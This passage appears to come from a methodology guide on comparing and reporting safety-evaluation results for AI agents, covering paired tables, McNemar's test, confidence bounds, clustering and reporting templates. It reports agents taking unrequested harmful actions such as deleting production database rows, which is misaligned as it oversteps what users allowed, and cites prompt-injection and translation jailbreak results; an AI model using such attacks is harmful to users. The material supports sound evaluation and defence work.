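Grouping retries by intention removes one distortion when evaluators compare two agents. Another arises when the agents' rates come from different cases.

Suppose a second invented agent, System B, faces the same 500 planned cases as System A. A has the lower failure rate when each system is scored on every case where it has a verdict, failing 18 of 460 (3.9%) while B fails 24 of 470 (5.1%). But B has the lower rate on the 435 cases where both have a verdict, failing 14 (3.2%) while A fails 16 (3.7%).

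Evaluators can catch a reversal like this with a four-step procedure:

1. Fix the conditions and the failure rule for both systems before the first run.
2. Find the comparable cases, on which both systems have a verdict.
3. Publish the paired table, which sorts these cases by whether both systems failed, only one did or neither did.
4. Report the cases left out and how each system did on them.

Here, the cases left out explain the reversal:

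| Systems with a verdict | Cases | A failed | B failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 435 | 16 | 14 |
| Only A | 25 | 2 | – |
| Only B | 35 | – | 10 |
| Neither | 5 | – | – |
| All planned cases | 500 | 18 | 24 |

B failed 10 of the 35 cases that only B completed (29%), but only 3.2% of the comparable cases. Those 35 were probably harder than the rest, and A's 3.9% failure rate excludes them because A's runs on them were inconclusive. If each system had failed its missing cases as often as the other did, A would have failed 28 of 495 cases (5.7%) and B 26 (5.3%).

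That assumption may be wrong, so the evaluators should find out why A's 35 runs broke and repeat them. If they can't, they should say that the comparable cases exclude a difficult group and that both systems would probably fail more often on the full set.

### The paired table and McNemar's test

Suppose the verdicts on the 435 comparable cases line up like this:

| | B failed | B passed | Total |
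|---|---|---|---|
| A failed | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| A passed | 5 | 414 | 419 |
| Total | 14 | 421 | 435 |

In 423 of these cases both systems got the same verdict, which gives no reason to prefer either. The difference between 16 and 14 comes entirely from the other 12, where A alone failed 7 and B alone failed 5. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether such a split is more uneven than chance would explain. If b and c are the numbers of cases that only one system failed, the test statistic is:

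χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If each system is equally likely to be the one that fails, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. This approximation is poor when b + c is below about 25, so evaluators with few disagreements should calculate the probability directly, as for a series of coin tosses. Twelve tosses split 7 to 5 or more unevenly 77% of the time, so the evaluators have no good evidence that B is safer. Even if all 14 of B's failures were among A's 16, the split would be 2 to 0, and two tosses match half the time.

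The original gap, 3.9% against 5.1%, isn't clear evidence that one system is safer either. Allowing for the overlap between the two sets of cases, two equally safe systems would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Readers need the whole paired table because the two failure totals don't determine the result of the comparison. Suppose one system fails 30 cases and another fails 20. If the 20 are all among the 30, the cases that only one system fails split 10 to 0. If both systems were equally likely to fail, a split at least that uneven would have a 0.2% probability. If the systems have no failures in common, the split is 30 to 20, and the corresponding probability is about 20%.

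### People and a classifier on 1,053 dangerous commands

In Anthropic's study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command, and auto mode's classifier judged the same commands, so the design is paired. The testers rejected 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone rejected 6.

Those counts determine the rest of the table. Both systems blocked 143 − 6 = 137 commands, and neither blocked 1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6 = 110.

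| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

McNemar's statistic is (800 − 6)² / 806, or about 782, so chance is not a serious explanation if the 1,053 pairs are independent.

The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The paired table shows that human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A reviewer who saw fewer prompts might do better, since the testers caught more dangerous commands early in a session.

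The pairs may not be independent for the classifier, since many testers may have seen the same command. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were. Suppose there were nine, each shown to 117 testers, and the classifier always blocked eight and always allowed the ninth. It would have blocked 936 of the 1,053, one fewer than it did. The 89% would then depend on nine commands, and testing a tenth could change it to 80% or 90%. Nine is a hypothetical number, but a count of distinct commands with the result for each would show whether the rate depends on so few. The human rate has less of this problem because 1,053 different people made the decisions, though they too may have seen only a few commands.

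The human result may not hold in ordinary work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have had the opposite effect. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are presumably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous ones. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex.

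Manual review is also the wrong baseline for users whose alternative to auto mode is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

The study counts only dangerous commands, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also report how often the testers and the classifier each blocked harmless prompts in the same sessions.

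### Matching the conditions, including safeguards

Two results on the same cases can differ because the evaluators scored them differently. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks on the same 50 requests with each of three models. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) under a model-based judge. The attack ranked first of the eight by keyword matching and last by the judge. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

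Evaluators must also decide whether "the same case" includes the same attack text. An adaptive attacker writes different text for each system, even in the same scenario. Trajectory Labs' test of Claude Code and Codex used fixed attack text. Anthropic says the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so that they would be new to every tested model. This may still favour one side, because attacks tuned on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on an OpenAI model, or Anthropic might have since reduced the weaknesses they exploit.

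Safeguards are the condition that readers most need to check. Trajectory Labs ran its scenarios both with and without them:

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Each column compares the companies' agents in roughly matching configurations, and each row shows the effect of the safeguards. A diagonal comparison, such as GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards against Claude with them, mixes the difference between the agents with the effect of the safeguards. Anthropic makes the opposite diagonal comparison, noting that GPT-5.6 Sol's rate with safeguards (5.83%) exceeds Claude's without them (0.09%). This is reasonable because GPT-5.6 Sol has the higher rate even though the mismatch favours it.

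But the test provides almost no information about what auto mode adds. If the 0.09% averages the same three Claude models that had no failures in auto mode, it corresponds to 2 successful attacks in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had hardly anything to prevent. Codex's Auto-review had many more successful attacks to prevent.

Even "safeguards off" can mean different things. In Trajectory Labs' test, it meant switching off the checks around a model that its developer had already trained to resist attacks. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, use "pre-mitigation" for a model before any safety measures, and urge companies to publish results from before and after mitigation. They argue that pre-mitigation results indicate how much harm is possible if someone bypasses the safeguards or steals the model, and that post-mitigation results indicate whether the safeguards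 work.

They had no access to unmitigated models, so they used a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge as a stand-in. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both since superseded, scored 70–75% on the test, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Only the compliance rates show this difference, but without the knowledge scores, readers could not tell how much o1's low risk depended on its safeguards.

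### Rates among flagged sessions

In ordinary use, two systems rarely face the same cases. Anthropic's August announcement also compares auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026, using only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It found that 6.3% of the flagged manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a production database.

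Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. But the denominator is flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't say how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions (both rates are invented):

| Per 10,000 sessions | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 300 |
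| Flagged, with serious unrequested harm | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Auto mode would have the higher rate over all sessions if the pipeline flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as the other system's (6.3 / 2.4). That could happen if auto mode sessions run longer and so contain more actions that might trigger a flag. The pipeline could equally flag them less often, which would make auto mode's advantage larger than it is in the published figures. Publishing both flag rates would settle which system has the higher rate over all sessions, counting harm in flagged sessions but not harm that the pipeline missed.

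### Case mix

Users also choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give Claude different work. The *case mix* of a rate is the mixture of easy and difficult cases used to calculate it. A difference in case mix can reverse a comparison even when the counts are correct.

Suppose evaluators count failures in 1,000 real sessions of each of two agents. System C mostly edits files, and System D mostly browses the web, where attacks are more common.

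| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| File editing | 8 / 800 = 1.0% | 1 / 200 = 0.5% |
| Web browsing | 20 / 200 = 10.0% | 64 / 800 = 8.0% |
| All sessions | 28 / 1,000 = 2.8% | 65 / 1,000 = 6.5% |

System D has the lower failure rate for both kinds of work, but more than twice the overall rate. The usual remedy is to apply the same weights to both systems:

Weighted rate = w_1 × r_1 + w_2 × r_2 + …

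Here r_1 is the failure rate in a category and w_1 is that category's share of the work the reader cares about. With equal weights, C's rate is 5.5% and D's is 4.3%. For a customer whose work is 90% file editing, the rates are 1.9% and 1.3%. D has the lower overall rate under any weights because its rate is lower in both categories. If each system had the lower rate in one category, the ranking would depend on the weights, so evaluators should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the rate for every category.

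Weighting can correct only for the categories that evaluators recorded. If System D's browsing sessions involved more hostile websites than System C's, the comparison within that row would still be unfair.

Leaving a category out of an average gives it a weight of zero. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, the average success rate across eight attacks is 26.8%, measured with their model-based judge. Including the requests sent without any attack lowers the average to 24.7%.

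### Driverless cars and human drivers

A driverless car and a person can't drive the same trip in the same traffic, so comparisons between them have to match miles driven rather than individual cases. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas.

Two systems' rates must use the same units to be comparable. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. Together they have one crash in 200 miles. If a driverless car drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, its operator records one crash in 100 miles. The driverless car looks twice as dangerous, although each human driver also crashed once in 100 miles. This happens because the human mileage includes both cars in the collision, while the operator's mileage includes only its own. Counting each group's crashed vehicles instead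 of crashes gives both a rate of one per 100 miles.

The choice of unit makes a large difference in practice. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Waymo takes its human benchmark from a 2024 paper by Scanlon and colleagues, *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data*, and later extensions of it. The benchmark uses police records and mileage for passenger vehicles, without freeways. Several adjustments bring the two sides closer together:

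| Difference between the two sides | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Some places are more dangerous than others | Use records from the counties where Waymo operates, and weight areas within them by Waymo's mileage |
| Human drivers don't report every injury crash to the police | Raise the human injury rate, assuming that 32% go unreported |
| Police records don't count legally parked cars or cars that nothing touched | Leave out Waymo's own incidents of those kinds |

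The results Waymo announced in September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles through June. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That benchmark is the average of five city benchmarks, weighted by Waymo's miles in each. The city benchmarks vary widely, with 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The reporting adjustment also raises the estimated reduction, but it doesn't account for most of it. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%.

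The reduction also depends on which crashes are counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, cites an earlier comparison over 7.1 million Waymo miles. Waymo's rate was 80% lower than the human rate for crashes with a reported injury, but only 55% lower for all police-reported crashes.

The study compares the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes in the latest data but only about a sixth of the human benchmark's. Yet Waymo had 88 of them, about half the 169 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Their share is high because Waymo's other types of injury crash were even further below the human benchmark.

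The benchmark reflects average human driving in the same areas, although Quartz (2026) described the human drivers as travelling identical routes. The mileage data are annual averages, so the benchmark also doesn't match the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that dividing by miles corrects a central weakness of raw crash counts, but that a valid comparison still requires a suitable benchmark and similar operating conditions.

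Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers in those areas, including drunk and distracted ones, so it is suited to comparing Waymo's cars with the driving they might replace. Comparing the cars with sober, attentive drivers would require a separate crash rate for those drivers, but public mileage records don't show how many miles they drive.

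## Putting an interval on the rate

System A failed 18 of its 460 evaluable cases, or 3.9%. If its evaluators wrote another 460 cases in the same way, they might well count 13 or 24 failures. The 3.9% is only an estimate of the rate they would find with an unlimited supply of such cases, and readers need to know how far off it could be.

The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, which is calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Its width depends mostly on the number of independent items in the test. That number can be far smaller than the number of rows in the results file, because ten attempts on one case produce ten rows but may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

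### An interval for 9 misses in 52

The textbook formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of independent items. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few items the interval tends to be too narrow, and with no failures it has zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the formula on 80,000 simulated datasets with known true rates. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

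They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors of that candidate. With z = 1.96:

Centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)  
Half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Anthropic's permission classifier missed 9 of 52 real overeager actions, so p = 0.173 and z²/n = 0.074:

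Centre = (0.173 + 0.037) / 1.074 = 0.196  
Half-width = 1.96 × √(0.00275 + 0.00036) / 1.074 = 0.102

The Wilson interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. If the 52 actions are independent, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eleven to three in ten. The textbook formula gives 7.0% to 27.6%, and the Bayesian interval is almost identical to Wilson's. For System A's 18 failures in 460 cases, the Wilson interval is 2.5% to 6.1%.

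### When nothing fails

A result of zero needs a bound on how high the true rate could be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent items all pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05  
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Claiming a rate below 1% therefore requires about 300 independent items without a failure, and claiming a rate below 0.1% requires about 3,000.

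The check on agents' actions in *Parallax* blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default setting. The upper bound on the false-block rate is 5.8%, which could mean almost 12 false blocks a day for an agent that takes 200 legitimate actions a day. The true rate may not be zero. Four of the 18 false blocks in the strictest setting came from a language-model reviewer whose verdicts vary between runs. The default setting sends the same kind of command to the same reviewer, so another run might have blocked some of those commands.

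In the same paper, the strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks and the default setting blocked all but three. With zero misses in 280, the upper bound on the strictest setting's miss rate is 1.1%, the same as the default setting's observed miss rate. The strictest setting may be better at stopping attacks, but a difference of three cases is weak evidence that it is.

This bound is one-sided because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the high side. A two-sided Wilson interval for 0 of 50 has an upper limit of 7.1%. Both methods are legitimate, so a report should state which one it uses.

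### How many items are 720 attempts?

In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.42%. But they were 10 attempts at each of 72 scenarios. If all 10 attempts at a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 4.1%.

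The truth probably lies between these figures. Statisticians measure the overlap with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. The rest comes from chance variation between attempts on the same scenario. With m attempts per scenario:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ  
Effective sample size = number of attempts / design effect

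| ρ | Design effect | Effective attempts | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 72 | 4.1% |

Evaluators can't estimate ρ from 720 identical results. They could use a value estimated from another system that failed some of the same scenarios, if they have its results for each scenario. Otherwise they can report the 4.1%, which requires no assumption about ρ. It is the upper bound on the share of scenarios where at least one of ten attempts succeeds, and the share of attempts that succeed can't be higher than the share of such scenarios. The bound does assume the scenarios are independent, which they wouldn't be if someone had written them as variations on a few templates.

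Combining the three models would give 0 of 2,160 and a bound of 0.14%, but this would count the same 72 scenarios three times.

Because of the design effect, extra attempts also add more information when they go to new scenarios than when they repeat existing ones. With ρ = 0.5, doubling the attempts to 20 per scenario would raise the effective sample size only from 131 to 137, and no number of attempts could raise it above 144, the number of scenarios divided by ρ. Doubling the number of scenarios, with 10 attempts each, would raise the effective sample size to 262.

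Cases can be correlated even without repeated attempts. System A's evaluators ran each case once, but suppose they built their 500 planned cases by pairing each of 50 tasks with 10 attacks. Cases that share a task may then tend to fail together. With about 9.2 evaluable cases per task and ρ = 0.1, the 460 evaluable cases give about as much information as 253 independent cases, and the interval widens from 2.5–6.1% to 2.1–7.1%. Cases that share an attack may also be correlated, which would widen the interval further.

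### Clustered standard errors

When a test has some failures, evaluators can measure the overlap directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences. If s_i is the result in row i, s̄ the average over all n rows and SE the ordinary standard error, then:

Clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different rows in the same cluster, such as two attempts on one scenario. If rows in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If every case has the same number of attempts, evaluators can get practically the same answer more easily by averaging the attempts on each case and treating each average as a single result.

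Adjusting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44. The square of their ratio, 3.05, is the design effect, about 9.3, so the test was about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10, so evaluators have to calculate the adjustment for each test.

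The width of the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, against which 42 of 720 attack attempts succeeded, depends on the missing scenario counts. The ordinary standard error is 0.87 percentage points, which gives an interval of 4.1% to 7.5%. If the successes all fell in five scenarios, the clustered standard error would be 2.7 points and the interval 0.5% to 11.1%. If they fell in 42 different scenarios, the clustered standard error would be 0.58 points, smaller than the ordinary one because the successes would be spread more evenly than expected by chance.

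Clustered standard errors, like the textbook formula, work poorly with small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they gave intervals that were too narrow when data were scarce, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals that contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. When there are no failures, the clustered standard error is zero, so the interval for 0 of 720 would have no width. Evaluators should use the bounds in the table for such results.

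The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired intervals from a table with one row per item. Its documentation paper attributes the threefold gap in standard errors to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller found that gap among different questions about the same passage.

### Errors that a larger sample can't fix

An interval covers only sampling error, which comes from the luck of which cases ended up in the test. If the cases the system meets in actual use differ in kind from the test cases, a larger test produces a narrower interval around the wrong rate.

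Anthropic's classifier missed 57 of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, which gives an interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. Its miss rate on the real overeager actions was 17%, far above that range. Testing it on another 10,000 synthetic attempts would have narrowed the interval but not moved it closer to 17%.

This is also why Anthropic cautions against reading the 7% miss rate from Apollo Research's synthetic attacks as the rate on real traffic. Apollo designed the attacks to expose the classifier's weaknesses, and Anthropic considers them more malicious than Claude's own unprompted behaviour. Harder attacks would suggest a lower miss rate in real use, but that isn't certain, because open malice may be easier to recognise than a well-meant action that goes too far.

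The 7% also combines attacks that Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier with a held-out set. On the held-out set, the stronger classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. If the original had missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the stronger one would have missed about 7.8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). Readers can't calculate an interval for the 7% because Anthropic doesn't report the number of attacks. With 100 attacks, the interval would be 3.4% to 13.7%, and with 1,000 it would be 5.6% to 8.8%.

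*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing the safety margin from engineering. Evaluators would treat the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use and multiply it by a factor to allow for whatever the test leaves out. A margin is sensible for a test of ordinary requests, but on a test of deliberately difficult attacks, the measured rate may already be higher than the rate in use.

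### From a test rate to failures in use

A rate becomes useful for planning once someone multiplies it by exposure, the number of items in use of the kind that the rate counts:

Expected failures = failure rate × exposure

Suppose a customer gives System A 10,000 tasks a month. The 3.9% failure rate applies only to tasks that include an attack, because every test case included one. Multiplying it by all 10,000 tasks, which gives 390 failures, would assume that they all include attacks. If 1 task in 1,000 does, the exposure is 10 tasks and the expected number of failures is 0.39 a month, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.61. If 1 in 100 does, the expected number is 3.9. The customer's uncertainty about how often attacks occur matters much more here than the sampling error.

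The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The exposure uses the same unit as the rate's denominator.
- The tasks and attacks in use are about as difficult as those in the test, or the evaluators have reweighted the rate to match them.
- The customer runs the same version of the system with the same safeguards, and counts failures by the same rule.
- The rate stays constant. Attackers who find something that works will repeat it, which can raise both the exposure and the rate.

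The expected number of failures is the same whether or not the tasks are independent, but the chance of at least one failure is not. If 10 attacked tasks are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − 0.039)^10, or about 33%. If failures come in groups, more months will have none, but some will have several. The estimate omits any harm that System A does without an attack.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of items that pass or fail. To account for exposure, they multiply the share of harmful requests in a category that a model fails to refuse by that category's share of real requests. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the categories' shares come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. Llama 3 Instruct (8B), a small model from 2024, refused 80.2% of test requests for sexual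 content and 79.3% of those involving violence or extremism. But sexual content accounted for 5.93% of real requests, and violence or extremism for 0.79%. As a share of all requests, the estimated frequency of harmful responses was therefore about 1.2% for sexual content and 0.16% for violence or extremism, a sevenfold difference despite almost equal refusal rates.

Yu and colleagues then add severity, using copyright claims against an invented platform as their example. They round each factor to a power of ten:

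| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the test | 10^−2 | Attacks on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded about 0.6% of the time |
| Share of queries that are jailbreaks | 10^−2 | 9,845 of 1,039,785 queries in WildChat |
| Share of infringements that reach court | 10^−3 | 3,944 lawsuits and about 2 million takedown notices a year |
| Queries a year | 10^6.5 | 1,000 daily users with 10 queries each |
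| Damages per case | 10^4.5 dollars | A typical US award of $31,591 |

The product is 10^4, or about $10,000 a year. Without the rounding it is about $13,000.

The denominators in this chain don't match. The second factor counts all jailbreaks, most of which have nothing to do with copyright, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The third is the number of lawsuits per takedown notice, but the calculation applies it to infringing answers, many of which no copyright owner will ever see.

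The damages figure of $31,591 is also too low for an expected loss. It is the middle of the awards on a logarithmic scale, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull up. Awards two standard deviations below and above the middle on that scale are $345 and $2.9 million. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, their average is about $400,000 and the expected liability is about $165,000 a year. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose a typical award so that rare, enormous ones wouldn't dominate the estimate, but a company would have to pay those awards too.

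They present the calculation as an illustration and cite the objection that AI failures arise from complicated interactions between people and systems and don't suit this kind of probability model. They reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk. That is a fair defence of the method, but a company that used the $10,000 estimate to decide how much insurance to buy could be badly underinsured.

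## Laying out the report and checking someone else's

Customers need to find a failure rate's unit, failure rule, safeguards and interval before they can multiply the rate by their own exposure, and these can be pages apart in a published report. The layout below puts the result in one sentence and the counts behind it on one page.

### A template, filled in for System A

The headline sentence follows a pattern. The evaluators replace the words in italics:

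> With *safeguards* and *number of attempts* per case, *system* *did what the failure rule forbids* in *F* of *E* evaluable cases *of this kind* (*rate*, 95% *method* interval *low* to *high*).

For System A, it reads:

> With its safety check on and one attempt per case, System A executed at least one harmful action in 18 of 460 evaluable cases, all of which included an attack (3.9%, 95% Wilson interval 2.5% to 6.1%).

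If inconclusive cases outnumber failures, the report needs a second sentence about them next to the headline rate. System A has 40 inconclusive cases and 18 failures, so its evaluators would add: "Another 40 planned cases produced no verdict. The failure rate would be 3.6% if they had all passed and 11.6% if they had all failed."

The flow of cases comes next. The breakdowns in the right-hand column are new, and invented like the rest of the example.

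| Cases | Number | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 500 | Each pairs a task with an attack |
| Inconclusive | 40 | Server rejected the request: 24; test software crashed: 11; incomplete log: 5 |
| Evaluable | 460 | One attempt each |
| Failed | 18 | Worst action at severity 2: 11; severity 3: 5; severity 4: 2 |
| Passed | 442 | Check blocked every harmful action: 23; agent proposed none: 419, including 12 cases with no tool call |
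| Comparable with System B | 435 | A failed 16, B failed 14 |

The event table has a column for harmless actions, so that readers can calculate the false-block rate as well as the miss rate:

| Events | All | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 6,900 | 69 | 6,831 |
| Not judged by the check | 2,300 | 14 | 2,286 |
| Evaluated | 4,600 | 55 | 4,545 |
| Blocked | 230 | 46 | 184 |
| Allowed | 4,370 | 9 | 4,361 |
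| Executed | 6,670 | 23 | 6,647 |

In every column, unjudged plus evaluated events must equal proposed events, blocked plus allowed events must equal evaluated events, and unjudged plus allowed events must equal executed events. The two tables must also be consistent with each other. If 18 cases have a harmful executed action, there must be at least 18 such actions, and there are 23.

Below the tables, the evaluators print the failure rule word for word, the judge's errors, and the versions of the agent, the safety check and the judge. If they made several attempts per case, they also report how many cases had no failures, one failure, two failures and so on.

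### Existing standards

The case table borrows from clinical trials. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) includes a diagram that shows how many participants remain at each stage, from enrolment through allocation and follow-up to analysis, and why the others were lost. It starts earlier than the table above, with everyone the researchers assessed for eligibility. Evaluators who select their cases from a larger set should also add a row for the candidates. The developers of ResGate, for example, would need one for the attacks from which they selected the 750 that had already succeeded. After allocation, the diagram splits participants into separate groups. Two AI systems can face the same cases, so their evaluators also need to report the overlap, which is 435 cases for Systems A and B.

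For jailbreak benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues propose a "minimum record" with eight parts, including the definition of success, the attack's settings and the labelling of responses. It covers what happened within each case in much more detail than the template does. Evaluators would keep every prompt and response in order, along with failed calls, retries and any output the judge couldn't interpret. They would also test the unmodified request with as many tries as the attack gets. The record is meant to let another researcher repeat the evaluation, which takes more information than checking a rate. Nguyen and colleagues say their own study lacks saved attempt histories and repeated runs of the whole experiment.

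The one-page card in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* is closer to the template in length. It gives the inconclusive share and the action rate, which for System A would be 448 / 460 = 97.4%. It also records details that most evaluators would leave out, such as the order in which the agent sees its tools. Bounite and Iklassov found that with Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 118 of 400 cases when the tool list was reverse-sorted and in 193 when it was sorted. An evaluator who noticed this could choose the more flattering order, and readers couldn't tell from the counts alone. The card therefore includes a rerun under identical settings and a measure of how many verdicts each such detail changes.

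The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. One of the draft's three sections covers analysis and reporting. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), that section covers the uncertainty from both the choice of test items and the randomness of a model's answers. It recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and that they qualify their claims. It also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

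The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to go further. They recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of the same task and how severe the failures are. Severity matters because an average counts a badly formatted answer the same as a deleted production database. System A's case table shows this difference by breaking down failures by severity.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find the most each model can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, evaluations of agents and the interpretation of results, although it notes that many of its practices also suit agents. An evaluator with a result like System A's would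 therefore find useful advice on running the test but little on reporting the rate.

### Six checks for a reader

Each of these faults has a symptom that a reader can spot without access to the logs:

| Fault | Symptom | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A rate without a count | A percentage with no number of items nearby | The numerator and denominator |
| A base that changes between rows | Rows or columns that look comparable but divide by different totals | The base of each figure |
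| Exclusions without a number | "We removed failed runs", or a total below the planned one | A count for each reason |
| Blocks presented as harm prevented | "Blocked 12,000 threats" | How many blocked events were harmful, and how many harmful events went ahead |
| A per-attempt rate read as a per-case rate | Several attempts per case but only one percentage | The number of cases with at least one failure |
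| A zero without a bound | "0%" or "stopped every attack" | The number of independent items and the upper bound |

Using different denominators in one table isn't always a mistake. *PromptArmor* (2025), which presents a defence against prompt injection, reports four rates in one table. The false-positive rate is out of clean tool results, the false-negative rate is out of contaminated tool results, and the other two rates concern 629 attack scenarios. The paper defines all four, so a careful reader can follow the table, but anyone who compares the columns as shares of the same total will be misled.

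*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that no attack succeeded against its defences across 400 evaluations of 55 attack types, but it gives no upper bound on the success rate. If all 400 were independent runs with a defence, the upper 95% bound would be 0.75%. If runs of the same attack type always gave the same result, the bound would be 5.3%. The 400 may also include undefended runs, since the caption to the overall results gives that total while describing both defended and undefended runs. In that case, the zero would rest on fewer runs, and the 0.75% bound would be too low.

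A judge's error rate can also confuse attempts with cases. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge wrongly marks 1% of the responses to failed attacks as successes. If an attack gets 50 tries at each request and the judge's mistakes are independent, the judge will credit the attack with about 39.5% of requests even if no response was harmful. A reader who sees "99% accurate" next to a best-of-50 result should ask whether anyone measured the judge's error rate per request.

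### The whole-number check

A failure rate comes from dividing one whole number by another, so multiplying it by its base should give a whole number again, apart from rounding. Let r be the published rate, n the base and h half a unit in the last published digit. For a rate of 5.83%, h is 0.005 percentage points. The count F must then lie in this range:

n × (r − h) ≤ F ≤ n × (r + h)

If the range contains no whole number, the rate can't be a single count divided by that base. Psychologists use a version of this check, called the GRIM test, to find impossible averages in published papers.

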